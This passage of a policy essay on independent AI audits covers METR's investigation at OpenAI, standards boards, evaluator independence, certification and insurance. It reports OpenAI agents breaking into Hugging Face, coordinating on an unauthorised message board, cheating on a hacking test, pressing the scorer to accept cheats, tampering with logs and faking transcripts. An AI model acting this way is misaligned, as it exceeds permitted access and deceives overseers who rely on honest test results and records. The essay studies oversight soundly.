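| What do they publish? | A detailed report on OpenAI; the Anthropic findings within a broader report | Detailed reports at least every three months |
| Who hears about serious problems? | No formal route in METR's report on Anthropic | A named senior employee, then the board |

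Developers would also have to publish which recommendations they accept, when they will carry them out, and why they reject any others. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to host embedded assessors, though only Anthropic's has committed to an ongoing arrangement.

METR's work at OpenAI shows what outside investigators can establish even with limited access. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days on OpenAI's premises after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the report, about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they had developed a way to cheat on every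 task in a hacking test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. Hugging Face could detect the break-in, but reconstructing the agents' reasoning required OpenAI's records.

Those records were hard to use. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were fakes. Reading every message on site would have meant:

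70,000 ÷ (3 people × 6 days) ≈ 3,900 messages per person per day

The investigators therefore delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full investigation should also trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and check whether the developer's fixes would work, which could take weeks or months. The six-day investigation is much better evidence of what OpenAI's agents did than of why their training led them to do it.

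OpenAI also had broad rights to redact the report. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report noted it. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, objected that OpenAI had imposed "extremely restrictive terms" and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board gets after a plane crash. METR's statement makes the published findings more credible, but it doesn't answer that objection, because OpenAI decided whether there would be an investigation and how much the investigators could see.

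### Who would write the rules and supervise the auditors?

More access won't make audits comparable if every auditor uses different criteria. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) argues that publishing additional fixed standards would do harm by multiplying inconsistent and outdated ones. It gives the example of AutoGPT, a program from early 2023 that combined several copies of a text model to carry out multi-step plans. Earlier assessments of the model had not tested for this because nobody had yet used it that way.

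One proposal is a permanent board that would write audit methods and keep revising them. After AutoGPT appeared, for instance, such a board could have told auditors to test models together with the software that people build around them. The board would also have auditors examine how a company develops its models. Before training a model, a developer might have to write down what it expects the model to be able to do, and an auditor would later compare that prediction with the result. If the model greatly exceeded the prediction, that would be a warning that the developer did not understand it.

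Manheim and colleagues doubt that existing institutions can do this alone. Companies often ignore voluntary self-audits, and common industry practice is not necessarily a good standard. Regulators can come to serve the industry they oversee, and different countries may write conflicting rules. Developers, auditors, governments and the public, including people harmed by AI systems, would therefore all need a continuing say in how audits work.

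The case against fixed standards is overstated. New York's formula for bias audits is crude, but it let researchers find missing data and made-up scores. A standards board could still be better than a fixed text for frontier models, whose abilities change quickly, as long as developers don't hold most of the seats.

The board that Manheim and colleagues propose would mainly write methods. Brundage and colleagues want a body that also disciplines auditors. It would be a non-profit modelled on the board that inspects US accounting firms, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The government would give final approval to its standards. This would give the body authority but also expose it to the kind of political pressure the accounting board has faced, so it would need secure funding and fixed terms for its members.

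*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed setting up their own organisation to test advanced models before release. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had suggested a body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees US brokers. But US law requires most brokers to belong to that authority. Without a similar law, an AI developer could leave the new body if it disliked a result.

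### Who pays, and who can say no?

Companies still choose the outsiders who assess them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central organisation to accredit and fund evaluators. The proposal resembles the central fund in Gujarat's experiment. Brundage and colleagues would require outside funding only from AAL-3 upwards, although they want alternatives to payment by the audited company well before then.

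METR took no money for its investigation at OpenAI, according to noze. But an unpaid assessor still needs donors, who may have interests of their own. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's independence standard, because it lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The standard's employment check also misses recent jobs and pending offers. In one hypothetical example from Bak-Coleman, a company offers an evaluator a job at four times the salary during the evaluation.

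A waiting period would make a job offer from the developer less tempting to an evaluator. Some senior US bank examiners have to wait a year before they can work for a bank they supervised, and Charnock and colleagues suggest similar rules for AI. But they warn that excluding everyone with past ties to a developer would leave too few experts. That is a good reason to accept evaluators who disclose a past job with the developer, but not to let them negotiate for a new one during the assessment.

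Evaluators also need access, and Bak-Coleman points out that AEF-1 can't stop a company from refusing to invite them back. A writer from Redwood Research replied in a comment under *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* that losing official relationships with developers would be "by no means an existential threat" to Redwood. The claim is plausible for an organisation that does plenty of other research, but less so for one that mainly assesses companies' models.

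In its conditions for embedding, the AI Evaluator Forum calls for several evaluation organisations at each company, protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that continues after an unflattering report. A company would find it harder to punish one evaluator unnoticed if others were still working there. But the next assessment would still depend on the company's goodwill unless evaluators had a legal right of access.

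Contracts can also keep bad news from the public. Charnock and colleagues discuss exit clauses, which let a developer block publication of the findings. These could persuade hesitant companies to take part, but they would distort what readers see. Suppose ten developers host assessments, four turn out to have serious problems, and three of those four block publication:

| | All ten assessments | The seven published reports |
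|---|---|---|
| Serious problems | 4 | 1 |
| Share | 40% | 14% |

If the developers had to disclose every assessment's purpose and dates, readers would at least know that three reports were missing. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving developers a narrow right to remove sensitive details but no power to block findings. METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) on nearly those terms. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models and approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, but they could not veto the report.

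Developers can also refuse to show an assessor evidence. For such cases, Brundage and colleagues borrow a rule from financial auditing that lets an auditor draw a negative conclusion when a company withholds evidence without giving a good reason.

### Certificates and insurance for ordinary products

Most companies that sell AI will never host a team of researchers, and the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) described the wider market for AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc. Researchers have produced some free resources, including the toolkit in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, which contains a chart of responsibilities, interview questions, a scoring guide and a template for the final report.

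Businesses can also buy a certificate. AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also arranges insurance for agents. An outside auditor checks the agent's maker against the standard, which covers problems such as leaked data and unreliable answers, and the process includes tests of the agent itself. A maker can combine this with SOC 2, which many buyers already expect from software suppliers. For SOC 2, an independent accountant examines a company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, over matters such as privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months.

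Suppose the maker of the applicant-ranking tool launches an agent that interviews candidates. A Type 2 report could show that the maker had properly restricted access to the recordings. AIUC-1 certification could add evidence about how the agent responds when a candidate tries to manipulate it. An employer would still have to ask for the agent's impact ratio for disabled applicants. The applicants would probably see neither set of results, because SOC 2 reports normally go only to customers and others with a business reason to read them.

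The insurance gives this route an advantage over most certificates. An insurer that accepts a lax standard has to pay more claims. Suppose a thorough audit cut the yearly chance of a $5 million claim from 3% to 1%. The insurer's expected costs would fall by:

(3% − 1%) × $5 million = $100,000

An insurer could pass some of its savings on as a lower premium, which would help pay for the audit. But this works only for harms that lead to claims. An applicant who never learns why an AI agent rejected her won't sue, so the insurer has little reason to care about her. Insurers may also refuse to cover AI at all. Brundage and colleagues, two of whom work for AIUC, ask governments to decide quickly whether insurers may exclude AI risks from their policies.

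### Whose harms count?

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that badly designed schemes could neglect the harms that most affect people, or "do more to protect AI companies than people." A company could, for example, answer a complaint about discrimination with a clean report on data security. According to the article, New York's hiring law seems to have been too narrow in scope to change employers' behaviour much.

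The proposals for frontier developers could have the same fault, because experts could run them without asking anyone outside the industry which harms to look for. Charnock and colleagues start with companies' internal use of AI. That focus matters a great deal if an agent escapes, but it does nothing for job applicants. Brundage and colleagues cover more, including errors that harm third parties and social effects such as addiction to AI.

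Members of the public can help decide what to test, even if they can't help test a secret monitoring system. Before an audit of the interviewing agent, the auditor could publish its planned questions and invite comments, as US agencies did when they planned environmental impact statements. An applicant with a stammer might ask whether the agent cuts people off after a pause, a question that an auditor checking for data leaks would probably never consider.

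### What would make a company comply?

A private standard binds only the companies that agree to it. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry group of leading AI developers, supports third-party assessments "where appropriate" to complement companies' own work. Under that wording, each developer can decide that a third-party assessment is not appropriate.

Small customers can do little about this. The *Position Statement* from interface, a European technology think tank, points out that carmakers can demand extensive certification from their suppliers, whereas European start-ups usually have to accept a big AI company's terms or go without. Governments are much larger customers, and Brundage and colleagues want them to require audits in their contracts, with the strictest requirements for areas such as health and defence. A health ministry could insist on an AAL-2 audit without new legislation,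 although this would not affect a developer that didn't want the contract.

Supporters of voluntary schemes argue that somebody has to try a method before a legislature can sensibly require it. METR's pilots support this argument, since they exposed practical problems that a law could now address, such as too little time and unclear rights to redact. But Charnock and colleagues point out that when assessments are voluntary, companies that let assessors in risk bad publicity and lawsuits over the findings, while companies that refuse avoid both. A law that applied to every frontier developer would remove that disadvantage, and Illinois could partly do this by specifying the assurance level its yearly audits must reach.
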